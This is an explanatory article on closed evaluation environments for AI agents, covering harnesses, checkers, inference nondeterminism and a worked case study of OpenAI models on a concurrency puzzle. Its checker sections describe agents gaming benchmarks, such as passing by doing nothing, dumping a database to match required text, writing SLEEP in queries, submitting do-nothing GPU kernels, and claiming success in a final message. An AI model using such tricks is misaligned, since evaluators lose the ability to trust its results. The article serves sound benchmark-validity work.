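# Closed evaluation environments for AI agents: automatic success checks, full action logs, cost per run and transfer between domains

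## What is a closed evaluation environment?

A closed evaluation environment is a self-contained world, usually a piece of software, in which an AI model works through a task step by step while a program records its actions and checks at the end whether it succeeded. The world may be a puzzle game, a database or a code repository on an isolated machine. The evaluator fixes its contents in advance, can reset it to the same starting point before each attempt, and gives the model no access to anything outside it. Researchers use these environments to test models that take actions, such as querying databases, editing files or operating other software, and must respond to the results.

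### A small example

Suppose a support desk keeps its open and closed tickets in separate database tables. The open table holds tickets 12, 17 and 23, and the closed table holds ticket 9. A language model is told to move ticket 17 to the closed table and leave everything else alone. It has four commands: list the rows of a table, add a row, delete a row, and finish.

The *environment* consists of the tables, the permitted commands and the rules for how each command changes the tables. A language model only produces text, so it needs a *scaffold*: the prompts that explain the task, the definitions of the commands (the model's "tools"), and the control loop that turns the model's text into commands and returns the results. The model and scaffold together form the *agent*. Any score measures the two together, and the same model may do better or worse with a different scaffold.

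The *harness* is the software that hosts the database, calls the agent, records what happens and runs the *checker*. The checker is a short program that inspects the two tables after the agent finishes. It returns "success" only if ticket 17 is in the closed table with its contents unchanged, the open table no longer contains it, and tickets 9, 12 and 23 are unchanged.

A *run* is one attempt, from the fresh database to the verdict. A *turn* is one response from the model during a run, and it may contain several actions. For example, a model can add the new row and delete the old one in a single response. The *log* is the complete record of the run, including the instructions, the settings, every action and its result, and the verdict.

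Suppose the agent copies ticket 17 into the closed table, never deletes the original, and ends with a message saying the move is complete. The run fails because the checker reads only the tables, not the message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, makes the same distinction for a flight-booking agent, where the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation, even if the agent's last message says the flight is booked.

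Terms vary between sources. Anthropic calls a run a "trial", a log a "transcript", a checker a "grader" and a scaffold either a "scaffold" or an "agent harness". *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reserves "scaffold" for the wrapping around the model and "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that runs the test.

### The loop, step by step

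A run begins with a *reset*, in which the harness puts the four tickets back in their places and removes anything left by an earlier run. The agent then receives its first *observation*, here the instruction and the list of commands, and responds with an *action*. The environment executes the action, which changes its state unless the action was only to look, and returns a result such as the rows of a table, a line confirming one added row, or an error message. The model reads this in-run feedback before its next response, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it. The checker evaluates the run only after it has ended.

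Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, write one round of this loop as

S → Y → A → O → S′

S is everything the system has at a given moment: the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved material, the available tools and the condition of the environment. The model generates a text Y from S, and the scaffold parses Y into an action, A = Parse(Y). The environment then returns an observation O, which depends on the action and on the environment's condition when the action arrives, and the system updates S to S′.

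Parsing needs a rule for model output that matches no legal command. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of six games for language models, notifies the agent that the action was invalid, executes a harmless default such as doing nothing, and logs the event. An evaluator who ended the run instead would report a different score for the same behaviour.

Feedback during a run is also weaker evidence of success than the verdict, because a message confirming that the agent added one row is accurate even when it added the wrong row.

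A run can stop because the task has ended or because an outside limit has cut it short. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on agents that learn by trial and error, describes a standard interface that reports the two cases with separate flags, termination and truncation. For language-model agents, Kirgis and colleagues list the agent's own judgement that it is done, a step limit, a timeout and a cost cap as reasons for a run to stop. Some limit is necessary. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes a test platform built from Atari video games, with an option to end play after a set number of frames because an agent could prolong *Tennis* forever by refusing to serve.

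### Four things that "deterministic" can describe

Evaluators often advertise closed environments as deterministic. The word can apply to the environment's response to an action, the test cases, the checker's verdict or the model's output, and some of these can be deterministic when others are not.

The environment responds deterministically if the same action in the same state always produces the same new state and the same observation. The ticket database does this if no command depends on the clock and no other user changes the tables. The test cases are deterministic if every agent faces the same ones. They may still look random. For example, an evaluator could generate fifty ticket databases from a *seed*, a number that fixes the output of a random number generator, and anyone with the seed could generate the same fifty again. *Evaluating OpenAI's GPT Models Through a Game* (2026), a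 study built on a puzzle about concurrent threads, used a fixed seed to put every submitted solution through the same 10,001 simulations.

A checker is deterministic if it always gives the same verdict on the same final state. A deterministic checker can still be wrong. For example, one that doesn't inspect the open table would pass the botched ticket run every time. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines two requirements. "Outcome validity" requires that the verdict be positive exactly when the task has succeeded, and "task validity" requires that an agent succeed exactly when it has the ability under test.

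The model's output is the difficult case. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the *temperature*, and raising it makes low-scoring tokens more likely. The software then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a toy customer-service agent with four possible next commands, each treated as one token, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1, the highest-scoring command, which looks up the order, has a probability of 0.637, so more than a third of runs would start with a different command. At T = 0.5, its probability rises to 0.869. A different token may only change the wording of a chat reply, but it can change which command an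 agent issues. That changes the observation the agent receives, and the two runs then diverge further.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw by making the software always take the top-scoring token, yet the output still varies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes an experiment in which one open-weight model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed his birth in Queens and 8 wrote "New York City".

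The lab traced the variation to how servers group requests. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group, which depends on how busy the service is, affects the order of addition. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks. After the researchers switched to arithmetic routines that add in the same order regardless of group size, all 1,000 texts came out identical.

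The repair slows the server down. On a smaller model, the lab's server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers in its normal mode and 42 seconds in the deterministic one, about 61.5% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from such work that bit-exact output is a tractable engineering problem. That seems right for models that evaluators can run on their own machines, but most evaluators of commercial models reach them through the company's interface and cannot control how the server groups requests. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports sparse divergences across thousands of completions from OpenAI's interface, even with fixed seeds.

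A closed design therefore fixes the environment's responses, the test cases and the checker, but usually has to let the model's output vary. Fixing the output would also hide the variation that users will encounter, because every run would follow the same path. Evaluators instead repeat the run and report how often the agent succeeds.

In a deterministic environment, an agent can score well by replaying a fixed sequence of moves. Researchers encountered this problem early on the Atari platform, where each game started in the same state and the same joystick movements always led to the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) demonstrated it with the Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence of moves and replays it with little regard for what is on the screen. In *Asterix*, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501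 for DQN, a well-known learning method. The researchers then introduced "sticky actions", which gave the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of the new one. The Brute fell to 308 points and DQN only to 3,123. A language-model agent that gets three attempts at a puzzle can't search by brute force, but it could reproduce a solution from its training data. Varying the cases by seed guards against both problems and keeps the test repeatable.

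### How the design differs from other tests

The older and still common way to test a language model is to give it a set of questions and compare its single response to each with an answer key. This costs little to run and works well for measuring knowledge. But the test of each question ends with the answer, so it can't measure what a model does after making a mistake. Paglieri and colleagues found a clear gap between knowledge and behavior in the dungeon game NetHack. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, correctly identified the danger of eating rotten food when asked about it, but often died from eating it when playing the game.

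Many agent tests let the model act but leave the verdict to people or a second language model. Anthropic compares these two options with checks written in code. Human experts set the standard of quality, but they are slow and expensive. A judging model can handle free-form work, though its verdicts can vary, and someone has to calibrate them against human verdicts. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid result differs from the expected pattern. For example, a strict checker might fail the ticket agent for writing a date in another format. An automatic check therefore applies the same standard to every run at almost no cost, but it limits closed environments to tasks whose success a program can recognise. It would be of little use for judging whether the agent's reply to an angry customer was tactful.

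Tests on live websites can also have an automatic check, but they are not closed. A page may change between runs, so a difference in scores may come from the website rather than the agent. Hydari and Iqbal point out that no seed can prevent this. Zhu and colleagues advise evaluators to freeze the environment when they release a benchmark and to avoid relying on external sites that keep changing. Agents with access to the open web can also find the answers. Kirgis and colleagues cite browsing agents that navigated to the benchmark's own dataset online. Live tests are closer to actual use. A closed environment gives up some of that realism so that two agents, or the same agent tested a year apart, face the same problem.

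The log records how an agent succeeded or failed, which a pass/fail result leaves out. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire repository branch. Both score zero, but they are not equally safe to deploy. A log also lets other people check a doubtful result without paying to repeat the run.

### Where the design came from

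Most of these parts come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. In the Arcade Learning Environment, Bellemare and colleagues offered dozens of Atari games through one interface, with a reset command, a score that software could read, and a way to save and restore a game's exact state. They chose games partly because other people had made them, which kept the experimenters' bias out of the tasks.

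*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) generalised the pattern by giving every environment in its toolkit the same two central functions. The *reset* function starts an episode, and *step* takes an action and returns an observation, a reward and a signal for whether the episode is over. The toolkit supplied only the environments, and users supplied the agent. An environment received a new version number whenever its behaviour changed, as when CartPole-v0 became CartPole-v1, so that nobody would accidentally compare scores from different versions. By default, a monitor tracked every step and reset. *Gymnasium* (2024), the successor that researchers now use, keeps the two functions and the versioning rule.

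In Machado's experiments, DQN learned each game by playing up to 200 million frames of it. A language model is already trained when it starts playing and gets the rules in a prompt, so the reward now serves mainly as a score rather than a signal to learn from. For BALROG, an early collection of environments for language models, Paglieri and colleagues took six existing reinforcement-learning games, described the state of each in words, and defined the agent as a model plus a prompting strategy. They ran several seeds of each game, and because the games generate new levels each time, a memorised solution is unlikely to help. In late 2024 the best model averaged about 33% progress across the games, and no model got past 1.5% in NetHack. Developers have long since replaced those models, but the same set-up works for newer ones.

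Common standards have come more slowly. In January 2026 the US standards institute NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmarks. In the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST describes consistent practices for validity and reproducibility as only beginning to emerge. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, excluded agent evaluations from the scope of its own best-practice document. The network noted that many of the same practices apply to agent evaluations, but that agent reliability, scaffold design and the configuration of the isolated environment raise further methodological questions.

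## How does the design work in one complete example?

In 2026, human-computer interaction researcher Sai Siddartha Maram tested eleven OpenAI models on one level of a puzzle game called *Parallel*. Each model had three attempts, with 40 turns per attempt and nine commands for changing and testing the board. *Evaluating OpenAI's GPT Models Through a Game* describes the approach, which Maram calls ParallelOPM. The study is small and some of its figures conflict, but it has all the parts of a closed environment and is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

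"OPM" comes from open player modeling. *Open Player Modeling* (Zhu and Seif El-Nasr, 2021) introduced the term for showing players computer models of their own play. Maram had earlier built *OPM Viz*, which let students replay their games of *Parallel* beside those of anonymous peers. In ParallelOPM, the players are language models, and the evaluator, rather than the players, studies the moves.

### The puzzle

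A *thread* is a sequence of instructions that a computer carries out alongside other sequences. Programmers can't predict how fast each thread will run, so the steps of several threads may mix in a different order each time, called a *schedule*. Suppose two threads each add 10 to a bank balance of 100. Under most schedules the balance ends at 120. But if both threads read the balance before either one writes, both write 110 and one deposit is lost. A program with several threads is correct only if it works under every schedule, and the schedules that fail may be so rare that ordinary testing misses them.

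*Programming in Game Space* (Zhu, Alderfer and colleagues, 2019) presents *Parallel* as a way to teach this problem to computer science undergraduates. Arrows represent threads, which travel along fixed tracks at speeds that change randomly, picking up and delivering packages. An early prototype used cars and roads, but students asked about lanes and overtaking, which made no sense in programming, so the designers switched to abstract arrows.

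The player coordinates the arrows mainly with two kinds of component. A *semaphore* is a gate that stops every arrow when closed and, when open, lets one arrow through before closing. A *signal*, which the original game calls a button, is a spot on the track that switches a linked semaphore between open and closed when an arrow crosses it.

In this example, two arrows follow tracks that share a stretch only one of them may occupy at a time, which programmers call a critical section. The player can put a semaphore at each arrow's entrance and a signal at each exit, and link each arrow's signal to the other arrow's semaphore. *Tracing Player Knowledge in a Parallel Programming Educational Game* (Kantharaju, Alderfer and colleagues, 2019) lists this cross-linking among the skills players need. If the first arrow's semaphore starts open and the second's starts closed, the first arrow enters and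 its semaphore closes behind it. As it leaves, it crosses its signal, which opens the second arrow's semaphore. The second arrow then goes through and reopens the first semaphore in the same way, so the arrows take turns no matter how fast either one moves. Both arrows could enter together if both semaphores started open, and neither could ever enter if both started closed, a failure known as a *deadlock*.

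ParallelOPM uses Level 8, "Cherry", an 11×10 grid with three threads. Each thread picks up packages and delivers them to a target cell. If two threads deliver at the same time, one of them fails. In *Parallel X*, a redesign of the game, McKee, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat such a collision as equivalent to a data race, in which threads access the same memory at once and the result is undefined.

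### The rules of a run

The prompt describes the board in words, and the model acts only by calling tools. Six of the nine tools change the board. They add a semaphore, add a signal, link a signal to a semaphore, unlink it, remove a component, and set whether a semaphore starts open or closed. A seventh returns the current state of the board. The other two are `run_test`, which runs a single simulation, and `submit`, which calls the checker.

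All eleven models received equivalent tool definitions and the same prompt, which was more than 280 lines long. The harness rejected any submission from a model that had not passed a test.

The checker runs each submitted board through the 10,001 fixed-seed simulations, 10,000 of which use random schedules. It rejects any board that fails even one simulation.

In its second attempt, gpt-5.4-mini finished within five turns. It reasoned at length for two turns, placed its components, ran one test and solved the level with its first submission.

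### What changed during development

The first prompt had only about 80 lines. In trial runs, models lost track of the components they had placed and didn't understand how changing a semaphore affected the threads, so Maram rewrote the prompt several times. A fuller explanation makes it more likely that a failure reflects the model's reasoning and not a misunderstanding of the rules. But if Maram revised the prompt mainly by watching certain models struggle, it may suit those models better than others, even if all models receive the same prompt.

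The rule that a model must pass a test before submitting was also a late addition. Early on, models would place a single component and submit immediately, which filled the record with meaningless submissions. Even with the rule in force, o4-mini placed four components, passed one test and then submitted 17 times in a row. The harness blocked 13 of these submissions, but it should have blocked 16 if every submission required a new passed test, or none if one passed test was enough for the rest of the run. Either the rule worked in some other way or the count is wrong, and anyone repeating the study would need the code to find out.

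The study cost several hundred dollars in OpenAI fees. To stay within that budget, Maram used one of the game's six available levels, ran each model three times and did not repeat runs that crashed.

### Results

| Model | Runs solved | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 3 of 3 | Used 7 components on average, with almost no revisions |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 3 of 3 | Solved one run in 5 turns with 80,000 input tokens |
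| gpt-5.4-nano | 3 of 3 | Averaged 293,000 input tokens and 1.5 minutes per run |
| gpt-5 | 3 of 3 | Accounts of its first run conflict |
| o3 | 2 of 3 | Efficient in the runs it solved |
| o4-mini | 2 of 3 | Submitted 17 times in a row in one run |
| gpt-5-mini | 1 of 3 | Requested the board's state 25 times in a failed run |
| o3-mini | 0 of 3 | Averaged over a million input tokens and 28 minutes per run |
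| gpt-4.1 | 0 of 3 | Ran 37 tests in total and passed none |
| gpt-4o | 0 of 3 | Passed no tests; three further runs crashed |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | Passed no tests in 40 turns |

Results differed most clearly between model generations. The three gpt-5.4 models succeeded in all nine of their runs, while the three GPT-4 models failed in all of theirs. Three runs per model are too few to estimate success rates for the models in between. OpenAI has since replaced these models with stronger ones, so the ranking is no longer useful for choosing a model.

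gpt-5.4-nano, the smallest and cheapest model in its family, solved every run, while o3-mini solved none. The ranking surprised Maram, who had expected from standard benchmarks that o3 and gpt-5 would lead and that o3-mini would beat gpt-5.4. Both gpt-5.4-nano and o3-mini are reasoning models, which generate "thinking tokens" to work through a problem before they respond. o3-mini used about 200,000 per run and gpt-5.4-nano about 19,000. Maram concludes that the number of thinking tokens is a poor guide to how well a model reasons on coordination tasks.

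The numbers support that conclusion only loosely. Failed runs usually last longer and so accumulate more thinking, which means the high total may be partly a result of failure. o3-mini kept reasoning for 38 or 39 of its 40 turns, whereas gpt-5.4-nano finished one run in five turns. The per-turn figures don't settle the question because they conflict. Dividing o3-mini's total by its turns gives more than 5,000 tokens per turn, but Maram puts its thinking at about 2,000 characters per turn, or roughly 500 tokens. Maram may have measured summaries, since OpenAI's interface returns summaries of a model's reasoning, not the full text. The two models also differ in age and training. The GPT-4 models produced no thinking tokens and solved nothing. A better test would run a single model at several reasoning settings.

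The behavioural records are more informative than the totals. Models that solved the level cleanly asked for the board's state once or not at all, and Maram takes gpt-5-mini's 25 requests as a sign that it had lost track of the board. That is plausible, but a model that checks the board after every change may be careful rather than lost, and the sequence of actions would show which it was. Maram also found that every model that solved the level had passed a test before turn 15. The submission rule guarantees part of this pattern, since a model had to pass a test before it could solve the level.

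Maram set out to learn whether models fail at such tasks because they lack the knowledge or because they can't accurately track a changing system over many steps. The results for gpt-4.1 hint at the second explanation, because it wrote coherently about what semaphores do but never passed a test. The BALROG researchers had separately questioned GPT-4o about rotten food in NetHack, but Maram did not question the models this way about threads and semaphores, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

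### Passing 34 tests and failing the check

In its first run, gpt-5 passed 34 of 36 tests and submitted its solution, which the checker rejected. According to Maram, the model had reasoned through one order in which the threads might move and built a solution that worked for that order but did not allow for others.

A bad solution can easily pass a test. On a board with no semaphores, for example, the arrows may happen to reach the delivery point at different moments. Kantharaju and colleagues warn that a successful test in *Parallel* does not make a solution correct, because the same solution might fail if the arrows moved at other relative speeds. McKee and colleagues found that the existing game's test function passed an incorrect solution about 33% of the time over 30 tests. At that rate, a player who tests a wrong solution five times has about an 87% chance of at least one pass. Requiring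 one passed test therefore stops a model from submitting without testing, but does little to stop it from submitting a flawed solution.

The full check is stricter because it uses far more schedules and tolerates no failures. If a solution fails under a fraction *p* of all schedules, the chance that it survives *n* randomly chosen ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A solution that fails under one schedule in 1,000 has a 96% chance of passing 36 tests in a row, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing the full check of 10,000 simulations. The full check can still miss very rare failures, since a solution that fails under one schedule in 10,000 would pass it 37% of the time. For this reason, the original game and *Parallel X* check every possible schedule when a player submits.

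This calculation assumes that each test uses a new random schedule. The original game does this, but ParallelOPM may not. Maram calls the 36 tests "single-threaded". If `run_test` always used the same timing, repeating it on an unchanged board would give the model no new information. The model could also change the board between tests, so some of the 34 passes may not be for the solution it submitted.

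Weak feedback is not necessarily a flaw in the design, because programmers also work with tests that cover only some cases, and a good agent should not treat a few passes as proof of a correct solution. The prompt explained the evaluation criteria to gpt-5, and these pointed to a stricter check. The rejected solution would have scored 94% if the run had been graded by the share of tests passed.

### Limits and conflicting figures

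Maram acknowledges the study's limits. Three runs can show that a model is inconsistent but can't establish how often it succeeds. A model that fails on Level 8 might do well on a level with two threads, and one that succeeds might fail with four. The models have different context windows (how much text they can take in at once), and some may have seen similar puzzles in training. Success at placing semaphores may not predict success at other tasks, such as customer support. A software error crashed the three lost gpt-4o runs.

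Maram also read the models' reasoning and sorted the models into four types. "Systematic Planners" trace every path before placing anything, and "Adaptive Explorers" plan and then test often. "Overcomputers" think at length without settling on a solution, and "Random Walkers" place components, test, fail and try again. Maram did the sorting alone, and no one checked whether a second person would sort the models the same way. The types also fit some models poorly. o4-mini is an Overcomputer even though it solved two of its three runs, and gpt-5-mini has no type. In *Oops, Not Now*, a more recent study of *Parallel*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten players about an AI helper in the game and checked how consistently they labelled the interviews. Two researchers independently labelled the 14 segments of one transcript and agreed on 92.9% of them before dividing up the remaining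 transcripts. One transcript is a small sample, but the check gives some idea of how much the labels depend on who applies them.

Several of the published figures don't match:

- **Runs and models:** Eleven models with three runs each make 33 runs, but Maram bases the four types on 34 runs across eight models. Eight of the eleven models produce thinking tokens, which may explain the eight, but three runs of each would make only 24.
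- **gpt-4o:** Maram reports three valid runs out of six attempted, and elsewhere refers to nine runs without a passed test. The nine may be the combined runs of the three GPT-4 models.
- **Thinking tokens:** o3-mini's average appears as both 182,000 and 202,000 per run, and gpt-5.4's as both 11,000 and 18,000.
- **Relative token use:** Maram writes that o3-mini used 25 times as many tokens as gpt-5.4-nano. The detailed figures imply about five times as many input tokens and eleven times as many thinking tokens.

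None of these conflicts changes the broad picture, but two others affect the main finding. Maram writes that GPT-5-generation models solved everything. This is true of the gpt-5.4 models, but gpt-5-mini, which belongs to the same generation, solved one of its three runs. Also, gpt-5's first run appears both as the failed submission described above and as a success in 11 turns. Both accounts could be true if the model revised its solution after the rejection and submitted again. Thirty-six tests would fit into 11 turns, because a turn can contain several tool calls. But if the run ended in failure, gpt-5 solved two of its three runs.

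Complete logs would settle most of this. They would list every run, including the crashed ones, with its token counts and the verdict on each submission. They would also show whether repeated tests of an unchanged board could give different results, and when the harness blocked a submission. Other researchers could then classify the runs themselves and compare their labels with Maram's. *Unlocking Open-Player-Modeling-enhanced Game-Based Learning* (Lin, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a web version of the same game, *Parallel*, that already stores each session in full, with timestamped events, board states and the player's decisions. Maram co-wrote that paper.

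### How students approach the same game

Students played *Parallel* for research years before language models did. In *Understanding Learners' Problem-Solving Strategies in Concurrent and Parallel Programming* (2020), Zhu, Alderfer and colleagues gave 44 undergraduates an hour to play five levels. They chose six at random to think aloud as they played, and identified three strategies from what these six said and did. In trial and error, students tried something without knowing whether it would work. In single-threaded problem solving, they concentrated on one arrow, and in multithreaded problem solving, they considered how several arrows affected one another.

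The six students spent an average of 19% of their time on trial and error, 35% on single-threaded problem solving and 47% on multithreaded problem solving. Trial and error was most common at the start of a level, and multithreaded problem solving became more common as students spent longer on the level. The two students who spent the smallest share of their time on multithreaded problem solving were the only ones who didn't complete all five levels. Six people are too few to establish a link, but the pattern fits the puzzle, whose difficulty lies in the interactions between threads.

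The behaviour of gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini resembled the students' trial and error, but the students usually moved on to other strategies, while the two models kept placing components for 40 turns without passing a test. gpt-5's rejected solution is harder to classify using the categories applied to the students. The model was coordinating several threads, so its thinking was not single-threaded in the sense used for the students, but it had planned for only one schedule.

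Another difference between the two classifications is that Zhu and colleagues labelled stretches of time within a session, while Maram gave each model a single type. Zhu and colleagues could therefore see a student change strategy halfway through a level, which a single type would hide. Agent logs would also allow labelling by stretches of time, and software could do some of the labelling. Kantharaju and colleagues divided students' game logs into short time windows and computed 65 features for each, such as how often the player took certain actions. They then trained programs to predict the strategy in use, with labels that one researcher had supplied and another had revised.

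The students' success rates are not comparable with the models' because the students played Levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, watched the arrows move on a screen and had no limit on turns. Students would have to play Level 8 under rules close to the models' to show whether it is hard for people.

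## How can a program decide success, and when is it wrong?

A checker can wrongly accept work that fails the task or reject work that accomplishes it. The likely mistakes depend on what the checker examines.

| Type of checker | What it may wrongly accept | What it may wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| Compare final states | Errors in parts of the state that it ignores | A valid result that differs from the expected one |
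| Run tests | Code that fails in situations the tests leave out | Correct code that breaks an unstated assumption |
| Sample random cases | Solutions that fail only in rare cases | Correct answers with harmless rounding differences |
| Explore every reachable state | Faults that its model of the system leaves out | Solutions too large to check in the time allowed |
| Check a formal proof | A proof of a statement that doesn't capture the task | Correct work that the agent can't prove correct |
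| Score on hidden data | Work that exploits a flaw in the scoring formula | Good work that the formula undervalues |

### Task validity and outcome validity

In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of questions that developers can use to check a benchmark's task validity and outcome validity. The task validity questions include whether the environment resets fully between tasks and whether a program can solve every task automatically. The outcome validity questions depend on the type of checker. The researchers applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

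One of the ten was τ-bench, in which an agent acts as a customer-service representative and must follow company policy while talking to a simulated customer. The checker compares the final database with the expected one and, on some tasks, checks the agent's replies for required text. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the database should end unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o (35%), and 6% on the retail tasks. An agent that replied with the entire database scored slightly higher, 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail, because its reply contained any required text.

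The checker correctly requires the database to stay unchanged. The flaw is mainly in task validity, because an agent can pass without reading the policy or looking up the ticket. This flaw also makes the total score hard to interpret. The highest airline score on Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, is 56%. An agent with that score could have passed every task that calls for a refusal and 29% of the others, or no refusal tasks and 90% of the others. Evaluators could report scores for refusal tasks and other tasks separately. They could also pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical permitted one and give credit only when the agent handles both correctly, so the do-nothing agent would score zero.

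Several groups have since repaired other parts of τ-bench. *SABER* (2025) reports that some airline tasks had contradictory booking policies and some retail tasks told the agent to use "the credit card" when the customer had several, and it provides a corrected version. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page reports known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, and the university's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26. Sierra, the company that created the benchmark, corrected wrong expected actions, clarified ambiguous tasks and tightened the success criteria in a later version, *𝜏³-Bench*.

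Sierra's announcement doesn't mention that an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. In September 2026, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reported that an empty run still passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks in the original benchmark, or 4.3%, compared with 6% in the checklist study. Because so many versions are in use, a τ-bench score means little unless the evaluator names the version.

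### Comparing final states

Comparing final states is most reliable when the comparison covers the whole state. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes a test of this on τ-bench. The researchers replayed a stored run that had passed, and it passed again. When they then changed the content of one database entry, the score fell to zero.

Checkers that compare only a summary can miss large errors. *Veritas* (2026), a study of how to generate checkers automatically, includes an audit of the official checkers of six benchmarks. One checker for a data-processing task compares five totals but does not check which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks even if the agent assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". Similarly, a checker for the support desk that only counted the rows in each table would pass an agent that moved ticket 12 instead of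 ticket 17.

A checker also needs to look at what should have stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues found that OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer use, checked only the parts of the system relevant to each task, so an agent could do damage elsewhere and still pass.

Some checkers look for a sign of success instead of success itself. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications, includes attacks that extract information from a database by measuring delays. The attacker sends a query that makes the database pause only if a guess about its contents is correct. The checker searched the database log for the pause command, SLEEP, but didn't verify that the database had executed it, so agents could pass by writing SLEEP anywhere in a query. When Zhu and colleagues fixed this check and a second flaw, the agents' measured success rates fell substantially.

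### Running tests

For programming tasks, the checker usually runs the agent's code and compares the results with the expected ones. It can find errors only in the situations its tests cover. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, includes a task about seaborn, a Python plotting library that mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to pairs of x and y values. The test covered only data with x and y missing from the same rows. One system's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately and stopped with an error if the columns then had different lengths. It passed the test, although real data often lack just one of the two values. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found incorrect patches passing the tests on about 5% of the benchmark's tasks.

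One way to find such gaps is to remove one piece of a known correct solution and run the tests again. *Veritas* tested DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, this way by removing a single block of changes from each reference solution. In 36 of 106 tasks, the incomplete solution still received full marks. *Veritas* counts all 36 as defects in the checkers, although some of the removed blocks may not have been necessary.

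Checking code without running it is even weaker. Another checker in the *Veritas* audit searches the agent's script for five text patterns that should appear in a proper survival analysis, a statistical method for studying the time until an event occurs. A single line of code that never runs can satisfy all five.

### Sampling random cases

When there are too many cases to test them all, a checker can draw some at random, as ParallelOPM does with its 10,001 simulations. A solution that fails under a share *p* of schedules passes *n* independent simulations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a solution that fails under one schedule in 10,000 has about a 37% chance of passing ParallelOPM's check.

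In practice the evaluator doesn't know *p*, only that no simulation failed. The largest value of *p* that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean pass just 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 10,001, this gives p ≈ 0.0003, so a solution that passes could still fail under up to 3 in 10,000 schedules. That may not matter in a puzzle, but at that rate a program run a million times a day would fail about 300 times daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million simulations.

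The bound applies only to schedules drawn the way the checker draws them. Suppose a simulator with two threads tosses a coin to decide which one moves next, and a fault appears only if the first thread takes 20 steps before the second takes any. The chance of this is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million, so 10,001 simulations would miss the fault 99% of the time. On a real computer this order could be common, for example if the second thread starts late.

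Some faults can never appear in a sample of test inputs, however large it is. KernelBench tests whether models can write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* page, the checker runs the generated code on random inputs and compares its outputs with those of a reference program. One task was to implement relu(x − 2), which subtracts 2 from a number and replaces any negative result with zero. If every random input lies between 0 and 1, the correct output is always zero, so a program that returns zero for everything passes.

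KernelBench also varied only the numbers in the inputs, not the inputs' shapes or their arrangement in memory. Zhu and colleagues asked a language model, o3-mini, to look for flaws in a sample of generated kernels and write tests that would expose them. They verified these tests by hand, then ran them on a large existing collection of generated kernels. The original checker had overstated the share of correct kernels in that collection by 31 percentage points.

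The maintainers have since fixed some of these problems. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes changes to the tasks and tests, along with tricks that models had used to pass, such as submitting a kernel that did nothing. Martínez and Sorensen (2026) write that the update added randomised testing and better problem sizes, but that its developers still consider a cheat-resistant score an open problem and recommend checking high-scoring kernels by hand. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, from June 2026, reports that KernelBench and two similar benchmarks still test each kernel with a fixed shape, number format and error tolerance. The researchers tried this kind of check on 15 correct kernels and 9 with deliberate bugs. They identified the bugs by using more varied random inputs and a more precise reference calculation.

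### What a fixed seed does

A fixed seed makes the verdict repeatable, but the check can still miss flaws. If a flawed solution passes under all 10,001 schedules that the seed produces, it will pass every time, so running the check again provides no new evidence.

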